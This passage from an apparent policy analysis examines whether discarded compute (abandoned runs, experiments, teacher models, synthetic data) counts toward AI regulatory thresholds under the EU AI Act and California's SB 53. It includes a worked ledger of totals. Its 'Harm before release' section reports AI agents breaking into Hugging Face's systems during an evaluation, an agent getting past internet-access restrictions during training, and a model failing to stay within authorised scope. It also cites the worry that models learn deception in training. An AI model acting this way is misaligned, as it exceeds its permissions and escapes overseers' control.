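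Counting discarded compute would help only against distillation. A developer that builds an efficient small model may have used little compute in total, and training across scattered devices makes compute harder to measure whether or not the discarded part is included.

The avoidance argument has a more basic limit, because moving work into an exempt category helps a developer only if the results still reach the released model. That happens when the developer trains a teacher, generates synthetic data or has software search for the best settings, but not when it trains a model and deletes it. A developer that moved half its compute into an abandoned run would release a weaker model. The third premise therefore fails for abandoned runs, and the argument supports counting teachers and synthetic data much more strongly than counting deleted twins.

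A developer might mislabel runs by describing one as abandoned after using its outputs as training data, or by training 20 candidates, releasing the best and calling the other 19 experiments. An auditor needs records of the abandoned runs to detect this. But a developer can disclose a run, and show that nothing from it was reused, without adding its compute to another model's total.

Even if regulators counted all the compute used in development, developers could still use more compute after release. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much compute per request can replace about 100 times as much training compute. They also point out that this makes every request more expensive, so developers may not want to use it to get around a threshold.

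### Whether anyone has done it

None of these works documents a developer that moved compute into an exempt category to stay below a legal threshold. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that little avoidance of the AI Act had been documented when they wrote, because companies were still working out how to respond to it. They rely on precedents from other fields. After the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to make plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as genetically modified.

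Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3 as a warning, but its published budget was not a filing under any compute threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which was just below 10^25 FLOP after pre-training, is closer to what one would expect from a developer trying to stay under a threshold. But one model near a round number is poor evidence of intent, and DeepSeek published the figures needed to calculate the total. Better evidence would be many developers reporting totals just below a threshold and few reporting totals just above it.

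The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that avoidance is rare, because enforcement has barely begun. Avoidance is also hard to distinguish from ordinary business. Epoch AI attributes the spread of distillation to small models being cheaper and faster, and a developer who distills for those reasons would act the same way as one trying to avoid the law.

The cost of compliance gives some idea of how strong the incentive is. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, or raise development costs by up to 17%. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a hidden teacher trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $35 million. No developer would spend that just to save €400,000, but one that already had the teacher for other reasons could avoid the duties at almost no extra cost. The estimates cover compliance in general,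 and the duties for systemic-risk models may cost more, especially if they delay a release.

### The Commission's power to designate

Defenders of a narrow count can reply that the European Commission can also designate models below the threshold if their capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission could therefore designate a student model that performed as well as the leading models, even if its teacher model was hidden.

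The Commission's power to designate models is a good answer to the worry that a dangerous model could escape the extra duties permanently, but a weaker answer to the worry that it could escape them temporarily. A provider must estimate its compute before the large pre-training run, and must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will reach the threshold, so the extra duties can apply before the model is on sale. For a designated model, the duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. Someone must first notice the model and gather evidence about it, and by then users may have had it for months.

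Designation also takes staff, and it works best if developers rarely avoid the threshold. If dozens of capable student models stayed just below it, the Commission would have to make a case for designating each one. The American state laws have no comparable fallback, so the avoidance argument is stronger in the United States than in Europe, at least for compute used for teacher models and synthetic data.

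### What a developer can afford

The resources argument rests on the premises that demanding duties should fall on organisations able to bear them, and that total development spending shows a developer's means better than the cost of one successful run. If both premises are right, a threshold should count experiments and failed runs, since the developer paid for them too.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) observes that scaling up models has required scarce resources, particularly chips and energy, so regulators could follow those resources to see which companies were doing it. Counting only the compute used to train each model can miss a company that uses far more in total. Suppose Company A uses 10^26 FLOP in a year on experiments and small models, none of which takes more than 5 × 10^24, while Company B puts 1.1 × 10^25 into a single run and does little else. At Heim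 and Koessler's prices, A spends about $70 million and B about $8 million, yet under that count only B has a model above the European threshold.

But if the aim is to find rich developers, a regulator can look at the developer directly. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating mainly the company rather than the model. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the number only as an illustration, and say the test could instead use spending on compute alone or accept either measure.

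A trigger of this kind includes discarded compute automatically and counts it once. The company adds up its bills, and nobody has to decide which model an experiment belonged to. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a model-based count raises, such as whether to count a stretch of training twice after a restart, or a new technique that brought no improvement. They write that these questions have answers, but that different states could answer them differently, so that the same model is covered in one state and not in another.

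They also imagine a developer using a covered model to discover a better network design, then using that design to train a new model below the threshold. A regulator would have to decide whether the second model is also covered, and whether the answer changes if people did much of the work. As AI systems take over more of the research, it becomes harder to trace which earlier compute contributed to which model. A test based on the company's spending doesn't require this tracing.

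Company-level triggers also have boundary problems. Like the purpose rule, the sample definition, which covers activities "intended to develop or train" advanced models, leaves room for dispute over uses such as chips that serve customers by day and run experiments at night. A company could also divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies are large enough for this to matter that an attempt would be conspicuous.

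Their more serious worry is that a spending test covers too few developers. Dangerous capabilities might spread to companies far behind the leaders, and they admit they have no very good answer for how to regulate such companies. Z.ai and MiniMax, for example, each disclosed research compute worth less than a quarter of the $1 billion threshold, while OpenAI's estimated spending for 2024 was five times the threshold.

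California's SB 53 uses training compute to identify frontier developers and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. The revenue test identifies developers with large resources, which is the purpose of counting discarded compute under the resources argument. But it would miss a company that has raised $3 billion from investors and has nothing to sell yet, even though a spending test would identify that company as wealthy. Adding a spending test to the law would fix this, but counting the company's failed runs toward a model's total would not, because its revenue would still be below the threshold.

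The argument from ability to pay also gives no reason to stop at discarded compute. Salaries, data purchases and idle chips are equally good signs of wealth, and none of them is measured in operations. The argument strongly supports a test of the company, which Epoch AI also suggests as a way to avoid disputes over definitions, but it does little to support a larger FLOP total for each model.

### Harm before release

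A model can cause harm without being released. Someone can steal it, its developer can use it internally, or it can act in unexpected ways during training and testing. A count confined to released models will miss the unreleased ones that pose these risks. Supporters of counting discarded compute can argue that a rule should reflect all of a developer's large training runs, including those whose models are deleted.

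Events in 2026 make the first part of this argument hard to dispute. OpenAI reported that agents in one of its security evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that an agent in a later training run got past restrictions on its internet access. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

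Ball and Ramakrishnan had given theoretical reasons to expect such problems. They argue that if a model develops a tendency to deceive, it will probably do so during training, when its abilities are hardest to measure. They also describe risks that come from the developer's conduct rather than any one model, such as failing to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies.

The danger from an unreleased model is not in itself a reason to count its compute toward a different model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the spring, abandons it in June, and releases an unrelated model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP in December. Adding the two puts the December model above the European threshold. The combined count applies only once the second model exists, so the developer has to assess and report on a small model because of a danger that existed in spring. A duty attached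 to the first training run would have covered the dangerous model while the danger existed.

The lapsed American proposal of 2024 took that approach and would have required reports on individual runs. SB 53 partly takes it too, since the largest developers it covers must manage the risks of using frontier models internally. The European Commission expects providers to manage systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including the large pre-training run. But the AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model and places it on the market, so it is uncertain which duties remain when a developer abandons a large model or keeps it to itself. That may be a gap, and a wider definition of training compute would not close it.

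GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that compute from a cancelled release can still be reused. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. If it releases a successor built on that base, the pre-training compute will count toward the successor's total under the European guidelines and, on the natural reading, under SB 53. Only the later training that OpenAI does not reuse is discarded, and for a model of that size, that compute is unlikely to affect whether the successor crosses a threshold.

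Training compute is only a rough guide to this kind of danger. The Hugging Face attack took place during an evaluation, which the Commission exempts as diagnostic work, and it involved many agents running at once. The harm they could do depended on their number, their tools and the strength of the barriers around them, as well as on the model's training compute. Two training runs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP create two chances for an accident, but that does not make either model as dangerous as one trained with twice the compute.

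### Inputs used up in production

Other areas of law also have rules for things that a producer uses but the customer never receives. These rules differ mostly because they serve different purposes.

The EU's carbon border mechanism puts a price on the emissions from producing imported goods such as steel and cement. Regulation (EU) 2023/956, which created it, defines embedded emissions as those released during production, including, for some goods, those from generating the electricity used. These emissions count even though the gas is not in the imported steel, because the purpose is to price the damage done in making it. Waste can raise the figure for each tonne sold. If a steelworks emits 220 tonnes of carbon dioxide while making 110 tonnes of steel, and 10 of those are too flawed to count as output, each good tonne accounts for 2.2 tonnes of emissions instead of 2.

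This would be the right approach if lawmakers wanted to limit the electricity that AI development uses, and the deleted twin would count in full. The comparison fails for a threshold for dangerous capabilities, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whatever product it came from, while a FLOP does no harm in itself. It also fails for teacher models. The regulation adds the emissions of certain input materials to those of the finished good, but a tonne of iron ends up in only one product, whereas a teacher can train any number of students.

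Food labelling is closer to the update rule. Regulation (EU) No 1169/2011 defines an ingredient as something used in making a food and "still present in the finished product", even in altered form. It lets producers leave processing aids off the list of ingredients. These are substances used during production, such as an agent that clears cloudy juice, which may leave traces with no technological effect on the final food. The label exists to tell people what they are eating, so what the factory used up matters less. But a producer must declare a processing aid made from a listed allergen if any of it remains in the food, because even a trace can harm someone with an allergy.

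The exception is instructive for AI because it depends on the effect on the consumer, not the quantity used. But nobody can test a model's weights for the experiments behind them the way a laboratory can test juice for residues. Processing aids also, by definition, have no technological effect in the finished food, whereas developers generate and reject samples because doing so improves the finished model.

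Oil companies face nearly the same problem as the deleted twin. Suppose a company drills five exploratory wells at $10 million each and finds oil in one. American accounting rules allow two treatments. Under the successful-efforts method, the company records the productive well as a $10 million asset and expenses the $40 million spent on the four dry ones. Under the full-cost method, set out in Rule 4-10 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-X, it records all $50 million as an asset, on the reasoning that finding oil requires drilling some dry wells.

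Under the successful-efforts method, the cost of a dry well still becomes part of the asset if the company drilled it while developing a field already proved to contain oil. The method excludes the cost of dry wells drilled while searching for oil. A similar rule for AI would count the steps that a developer loses and repeats during the main run, but not exploratory experiments.

Regulators can tolerate two methods in oil accounting because investors know which one a company uses and can adjust for it. A compute threshold doesn't allow that adjustment, so two developers with identical projects could fall on different sides of it if they counted differently. The full-cost method also gives only limited support for counting discarded compute. It pools costs by country instead of assigning the cost of dry wells to the successful one, so its nearest equivalent in AI is a total for the whole company.

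## One project counted under five definitions

Developers who follow different definitions can report very different totals for the same work. The ledger below shows a hypothetical project that produces one language model. One unit is 10^24 FLOP, so the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is 10 units.

The developer pre-trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which takes 6.0 units. During that run, its engineers discard another 0.5 units of training by returning to earlier checkpoints. Earlier, they abandoned a similar run after 4.0 units and deleted the weights. Experiments take 5.0 units. Generating private synthetic text takes 1.0 unit, and the developer keeps a tenth of the text.

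Reinforcement learning takes 2.0 units, with 0.8 for parameter updates and 1.2 for generating and scoring rollouts, including 0.4 for rollouts that led to no update. The developer also trains a teacher model, which takes 20 units, and running it to predict tokens for the student takes another 0.8. Training a reward model takes 0.2, recomputing activations during the final pre-training takes 1.5, and safety evaluations take 0.2. Altogether, the machines perform 41.2 units of work.

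A question mark in the table means that the entry is open to dispute.

| Ledger line | Units | Strict update rule | Joint Research Centre framework | Commission guidelines | Literal purpose rule | Project rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Steps undone by rollbacks | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Abandoned run | 4.0 | 0 | 0 | 0? | 4.0? | 4.0 |
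| Experiments | 5.0 | 0 | 0 | 0? | 5.0? | 5.0? |
| Private synthetic data | 1.0 | 0 | 0? | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Reinforcement learning updates | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rollouts that led to an update | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Rollouts that led to no update | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4? | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Training the teacher | 20.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20.0? | 20.0? |
| Running the teacher | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8? | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
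| Training the reward model | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Recomputation | 1.5 | 0? | 0 | 0 | 0? | 1.5 |
| Safety evaluations | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 41.2 | 6.8 | 8.8 | 9.8 | 39.5 | 41.0 |

### How the totals arise

The strict update rule counts only the passes that changed the released weights, in pre-training and in reinforcement learning. The 6.0 units already include training on the synthetic text the developer kept and on the teacher's predictions. For that text and those predictions, the rule leaves out only the compute used to produce them.

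The framework that Erben and colleagues wrote for the Joint Research Centre adds computation that depends on the model's current state, including the rollouts. It also adds the 0.8 units for running the teacher, because the researchers list a teacher's token probabilities among the inputs that count.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, the developer must also count the private synthetic data, which brings the total to 9.8. Nine-tenths of that data never reached the model. If the developer counted only the tenth it kept, the total would be 8.9.

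The literal purpose rule covers nearly all of this work, because the developer meant it to produce a better model. The rule leaves out the evaluations, which only measure the model, and the recomputation, which only saves memory. The teacher accounts for half of the 39.5 units.

Casper and colleagues' project rule also counts the recomputation, because they object to leaving out operations that the hardware performed. The rule still excludes the evaluations, on the assumption that they served only to reduce risks to society.

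### Which entries are open to dispute

Of the five totals, only the Commission's could cross the threshold because of a disputed entry. It rises from 9.8 to 10.3 if the training steps undone by rollbacks count.

The guidelines support either excluding or counting the undone steps. A provider could exclude them because the engineers threw away the resulting weights, so the steps added nothing to the model's capabilities. But the Commission also wants providers to include any compute that contributes directly to parameter updates "in the model", and it treats a model as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run. On that view, the steps did update the model, even though the engineers later reversed the updates.

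Other facts about the project could change the Commission's total by more. If the developer planned the abandoned run as one of two candidates and meant to keep the better one, there is a case for adding its 4.0 units, which would raise the total to 13.8. If software ran the experiments and passed the best settings to the main run without anyone learning from the results, the 5.0 units for experiments may count too. If the developer publishes its synthetic data, the total falls to 8.8.

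The Joint Research Centre framework is slightly inconsistent about the 0.4 units of rollouts that led to no update. They meet the test for inclusion because the model generated them in its current state. But in an annex, Erben and colleagues let developers exclude operations whose outputs never enter the calculations that update the weights. Without those rollouts, the total is 8.4.

The 0.8 units for running the teacher are also debatable under that framework. The researchers count the compute used to produce a teacher's probabilities because they regard those probabilities as tailored to the student. But a teacher with fixed weights gives the same probabilities for the same text whichever student is learning, so the probabilities are reusable. If the teacher had written ordinary text, the researchers would exclude the 0.8 units, as they exclude the developer's own synthetic text. Counting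 the developer's text, in line with recital 111 of the AI Act, would bring their total to 9.8, the same as the Commission's.

The disputes over the purpose rule involve far more compute, but they don't affect the outcome. One could argue that the teacher, the abandoned run and the small test models in the experiments are all separate models, so work on them was not meant to enhance "the model". Removing all three leaves 10.5 units, still above the threshold. Treating recomputation as part of pre-training instead raises the total to 41.0.

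Casper and colleagues describe basic research as a grey area under the project rule, so some of the experiments might not count. The teacher's compute would not count if the teacher were a free, openly available model that existed before the project. Without the teacher or any of the experiments, the total would be 16.0.

### Measuring from hardware and from architecture

Agreeing on a definition still leaves the developer to measure the amounts. The European Commission accepts two common methods. The architecture-based method is the usual formula, 6 × P × D, or 6PD for short. The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

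C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the number of seconds they ran, H their top speed in operations per second, and U the share of that speed they achieved.

Suppose the developer used 5,000 chips for the final pre-training run, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, close to that of NVIDIA's H100. The run lasted 4 million seconds, or about 46 days, and the chips averaged 40% of their top speed. The hardware-based estimate is then 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP, compared with an architecture-based estimate of 6.0 × 10^24. The hardware figure is higher because it includes 0.5 units of training that the engineers undid and 1.5 units of recomputation.

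Recomputation alone can make the estimates differ by a third, since recomputing every activation raises the chips' work from 6PD to 8PD. The developer in this example recomputed three-quarters of the activations, so its chips performed 7.5PD.

The hardware-based method can leave out some computation, because its result depends on the utilisation figure the developer enters. Engineers often measure training efficiency by model FLOP utilisation, which Erben and colleagues describe. It compares the number of tokens the chips process per second with the most they could process. This measure counts only the operations the model needs for each token, so recomputation lowers the utilisation and leaves the compute total unchanged.

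The 5,000 chips could have performed 20 units if they had run at top speed throughout. The surviving training took 6.0 units, or 30% of that. Entering 30% utilisation instead of 40% lowers the hardware-based estimate from 8.0 units to 6.0, which matches the architecture-based one. If the developer includes the tokens in the undone steps, utilisation is 32.5% and the estimate is 6.5. The Commission asks for average utilisation without specifying which kind, and this affects how its exemption for recomputation applies. A developer that enters 40% should subtract the 1.5 units of recomputation, but one that enters 30% has already left them out and would be subtracting them twice.

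Outsiders usually have to guess utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the institute's methods, puts it at around 30% to 50% for large training runs, which gives an estimate of 6 to 10 units for this run. Because of that uncertainty, the institute prefers to count operations from the architecture when it has the figures. The Commission uses 50% in its examples, which would give this run 10 units before anything else is counted.

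The number format also matters. Chips can perform about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and both the Commission and the Frontier Model Forum count every operation equally, whatever its precision. If a developer trained with 8-bit numbers but calculated compute from the chips' top speed for 16-bit numbers, assuming the same utilisation, it would report about half the true figure.

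The architecture-based method has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out anything that nobody enters in the formula. Even for the final run, the simple formula omits some of the computation that relates the tokens in a long text to one another. Erben and colleagues report that it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. A correction of the same proportion would add 0.4 units to the invented run and move the Commission's total from 9.8 to 10.2, so simplifying the formula can matter as much as the dispute over rollbacks.

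Hardware data from the whole project would include all 41.2 units, as long as the developer did everything on its own machines and measured the operations they performed. Calculating the 9.8 figure from that data means assigning each job to a line in the ledger, which is hard when two processes share a chip, because current tools can't report utilisation separately for each process.

Erben and colleagues would require both estimates and take their geometric mean, the square root of their product. For the final pre-training run, the mean of 8.0 and 6.0 is 6.9. (In their annex, they recommend the harmonic mean, which also gives 6.9 here.) This average counts almost half of the undone steps and recomputation that the 6.0 leaves out. Under their framework, the project's total would rise from 8.8 to about 9.7. A developer could avoid the increase by basing its hardware estimate on 30% utilisation.

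### What the error margins cover

The European Commission lets providers use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. A developer that reports 9.8 units is therefore claiming that the true amount is between about 6.9 and 12.7.

The 20% in the study by Erben and colleagues is the limit on what a developer may leave out of its detailed records, not an allowance for error. Of the 8.8 units under their framework, running the teacher makes up 9% and would need no detailed account of its own, while reinforcement learning makes up 23% and would need one.

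The Frontier Model Forum allows approximations in the calculation, such as ignoring the small operations that rescale values between layers, if together they change the total by less than 5%. For a total of 9.8 units, 5% is 0.49 units, so an omission as large as the undone steps would slightly exceed the limit.

The next table compares the main disputes over the Commission's total with its 30% margin, which is 2.9 units on a report of 9.8.

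| Disputed item | Change to the total of 9.8 | Size of the change | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts that led to no update | −0.4 | 4% | Yes |
| Steps undone by rollbacks | +0.5 | 5% | Yes |
| Rejected synthetic data | −0.9 | 9% | Yes |
| Recomputation | +1.5 | 15% | Yes |
| Abandoned run | +4.0 | 41% | No |
| Experiments | +5.0 | 51% | No |
| Training the teacher | +20.0 | 204% | No |

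The smaller disputes fall within the 30% margin even when combined. If the undone steps, the recomputation and the training of the reward model all counted, the total would be 12.0, which is within 30% of the reported 9.8. Adding only the abandoned run to the reported figure would give 13.8, which is outside the margin. If the true figure were 9.8, the strict update rule's 6.8 would be too low to report, since 30% above 6.8 is only 8.8.

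However, a margin for accuracy does not determine whether a model is above the threshold. Both 9.8 and 10.3 would be acceptable estimates of the same project, but only 10.3 is above 10. The Commission allows the margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, so a developer that knows its total is 10.3 cannot report 9.8 as its best judgement.

Uncertainty may be a reason for a developer just below the threshold to notify. The Commission says notification may be required once a provider can reasonably foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to reach the threshold. If 9.8 is the middle of a range from 6.9 to 12.7, the chance that the true total is above 10 is not far below one-half. But the Commission also tells providers whose estimate is below the threshold to keep monitoring their compute, and it doesn't specify what probability counts as "reasonably likely".

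### Notifying before the outcome is known

The two-week period for notifying the European Commission can start before the large pre-training run, when providers first estimate their cumulative compute. At that point, a developer can't know which steps its engineers will undo or which run they will abandon.

In the typical timetable that Erben and colleagues describe, a developer plans its infrastructure 3 to 12 months before training, tests its design on small models 2 to 6 weeks before, and commits its chips between a few days and two weeks before. Training then usually takes 2 to 6 months. The researchers recommend notification when the developer commits its chips, the last point before it uses most of the compute. Developers mostly decide what to discard later.

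Suppose the developer in the ledger planned two full-size runs from the start, each of 6.0 units, to see which turned out better. Synthetic data, running the teacher and reinforcement learning add 3.8 units to whichever model it keeps. If the two runs count as separate models, each has a planned total of 9.8, and the developer can start without notifying. If both runs count toward one model because both are needed for the selection, the planned total is 15.8, and the developer must notify before either run begins. If it later stops one run at 4.0 units, the total falls to 13.8, but the notification deadline has already passed.

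The status of the abandoned run can also change after training ends. If the developer averages the two sets of weights instead of deleting one, the 4.0 units clearly count under the guidelines, and the total rises to 13.8, which puts the model over the threshold without any further training. The two-week period presumably starts when the developer decides to combine the weights, since it had no reason to expect that total before then.

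Rollbacks cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. The developer plans to use 9.8 units, which leaves 0.2 below the threshold. If undone steps count, the model will cross the threshold once engineers undo just over 3% of its pre-training, which could happen at any point in the run.

One remedy would be for developers to notify the Commission in stages. Erben and colleagues propose a first notification three to four weeks before training, a fuller one after training, and another when the model is final. They don't connect this with discarded compute, but staged notification would suit it well. The developer could first report the planned total of 15.8 with both candidates listed, then state at the end which run it had kept. The Commission would spend staff time on some models that end up below the threshold, but it would also learn of the abandoned run while the records were fresh.

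### Checking that compute was discarded

A developer that reports 9.8 units also claims that nothing from the abandoned run reached the released model. Records of chip use can prove that the run took place, but showing that nobody reused its weights or trained on text it generated requires other evidence.

Itemised reports are a starting point. Casper and colleagues want each activity reported with its purpose, the calculation, the resulting cost and compute, and the reasons for any estimate or exemption. For the invented project, this would produce something close to the ledger above. Their list omits what happened to the results, because the project rule counts the abandoned run whether or not its results were used. A regulator using the Commission's definition would have to ask for that information as well.

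The AI Act already requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training compute, training time and energy use, and to give this information to the AI Office on request. That duty covers models below 10^25 FLOP, with exemptions for some open-source models. But the Commission's narrower definition of training compute applies to models without systemic risk, so a developer that considers itself below the threshold could record 6.8 units. The documentation would then omit both the 9.8 units that count toward the higher threshold and the 31.4 that the developer left out of that total.

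Comparing the two kinds of estimate may not reveal the omission. Erben and colleagues suggest that a mismatch of more than tenfold would be evidence that a provider had broken the rules, but the whole project's 41.2 units are only about six times the 6.8 counted under the strict update rule. Smaller gaps have innocent explanations, since estimates made in good faith by the two methods can differ by a factor of two.

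Detailed logs would be more useful, but they are hard to handle at this scale. According to the same study, some piece of hardware fails about every 30 minutes when 100,000 chips are in use. The researchers therefore suggest that regulators accept the total running time and averages for utilisation and the number of chips in use. Regulators could use this summary to confirm the 8.0 units in the example, but not to determine how many of those units came from recomputation or undone steps.

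To check the abandoned run, an auditor would need a different kind of log, one that records which checkpoint each run started from and which data it used. If the final model started from random weights and none of its data came from the abandoned model, the claim is probably true. The auditor would still be relying on the developer's own records. Rerunning part of the training could test some of them, but only approximately, because repeating the same training can give different results.

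Cloud companies can supply evidence that the developer doesn't control. Erben and colleagues think cloud companies' records are enough to spot a large training run, but give only an upper limit on its size. A cloud company could confirm that something big enough to be the abandoned run took place, but not whether its results were reused. The evidence is less independent when the developer and the cloud company are part of the same corporate group, and a developer could split its work among several suppliers. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so getting the records may require help from other governments.

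Epoch AI estimates some models' compute from their benchmark scores by fitting curves to models whose compute is known. A model that scores far above what its reported compute predicts may have had an undisclosed teacher model, or it may just have better data or methods. Differences in data and methods affect scores much more than the gap between 9.8 and 10.3 units does.

Employees are probably the best source on whether a supposedly discarded run was in fact unused, because they know where the training data and starting weights came from. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers at AI developers and cloud companies. An engineer who saw the abandoned model generate training text could report what chip records would not show.

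The AI Office has begun to use its power to demand information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. According to Mondaq, some requests concerned safety, security and monitoring, and others concerned copyright and summaries of training data. Apparently none concerned how a provider had counted its compute. If a provider's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model, but testing would not reveal which runs the developer had discarded.
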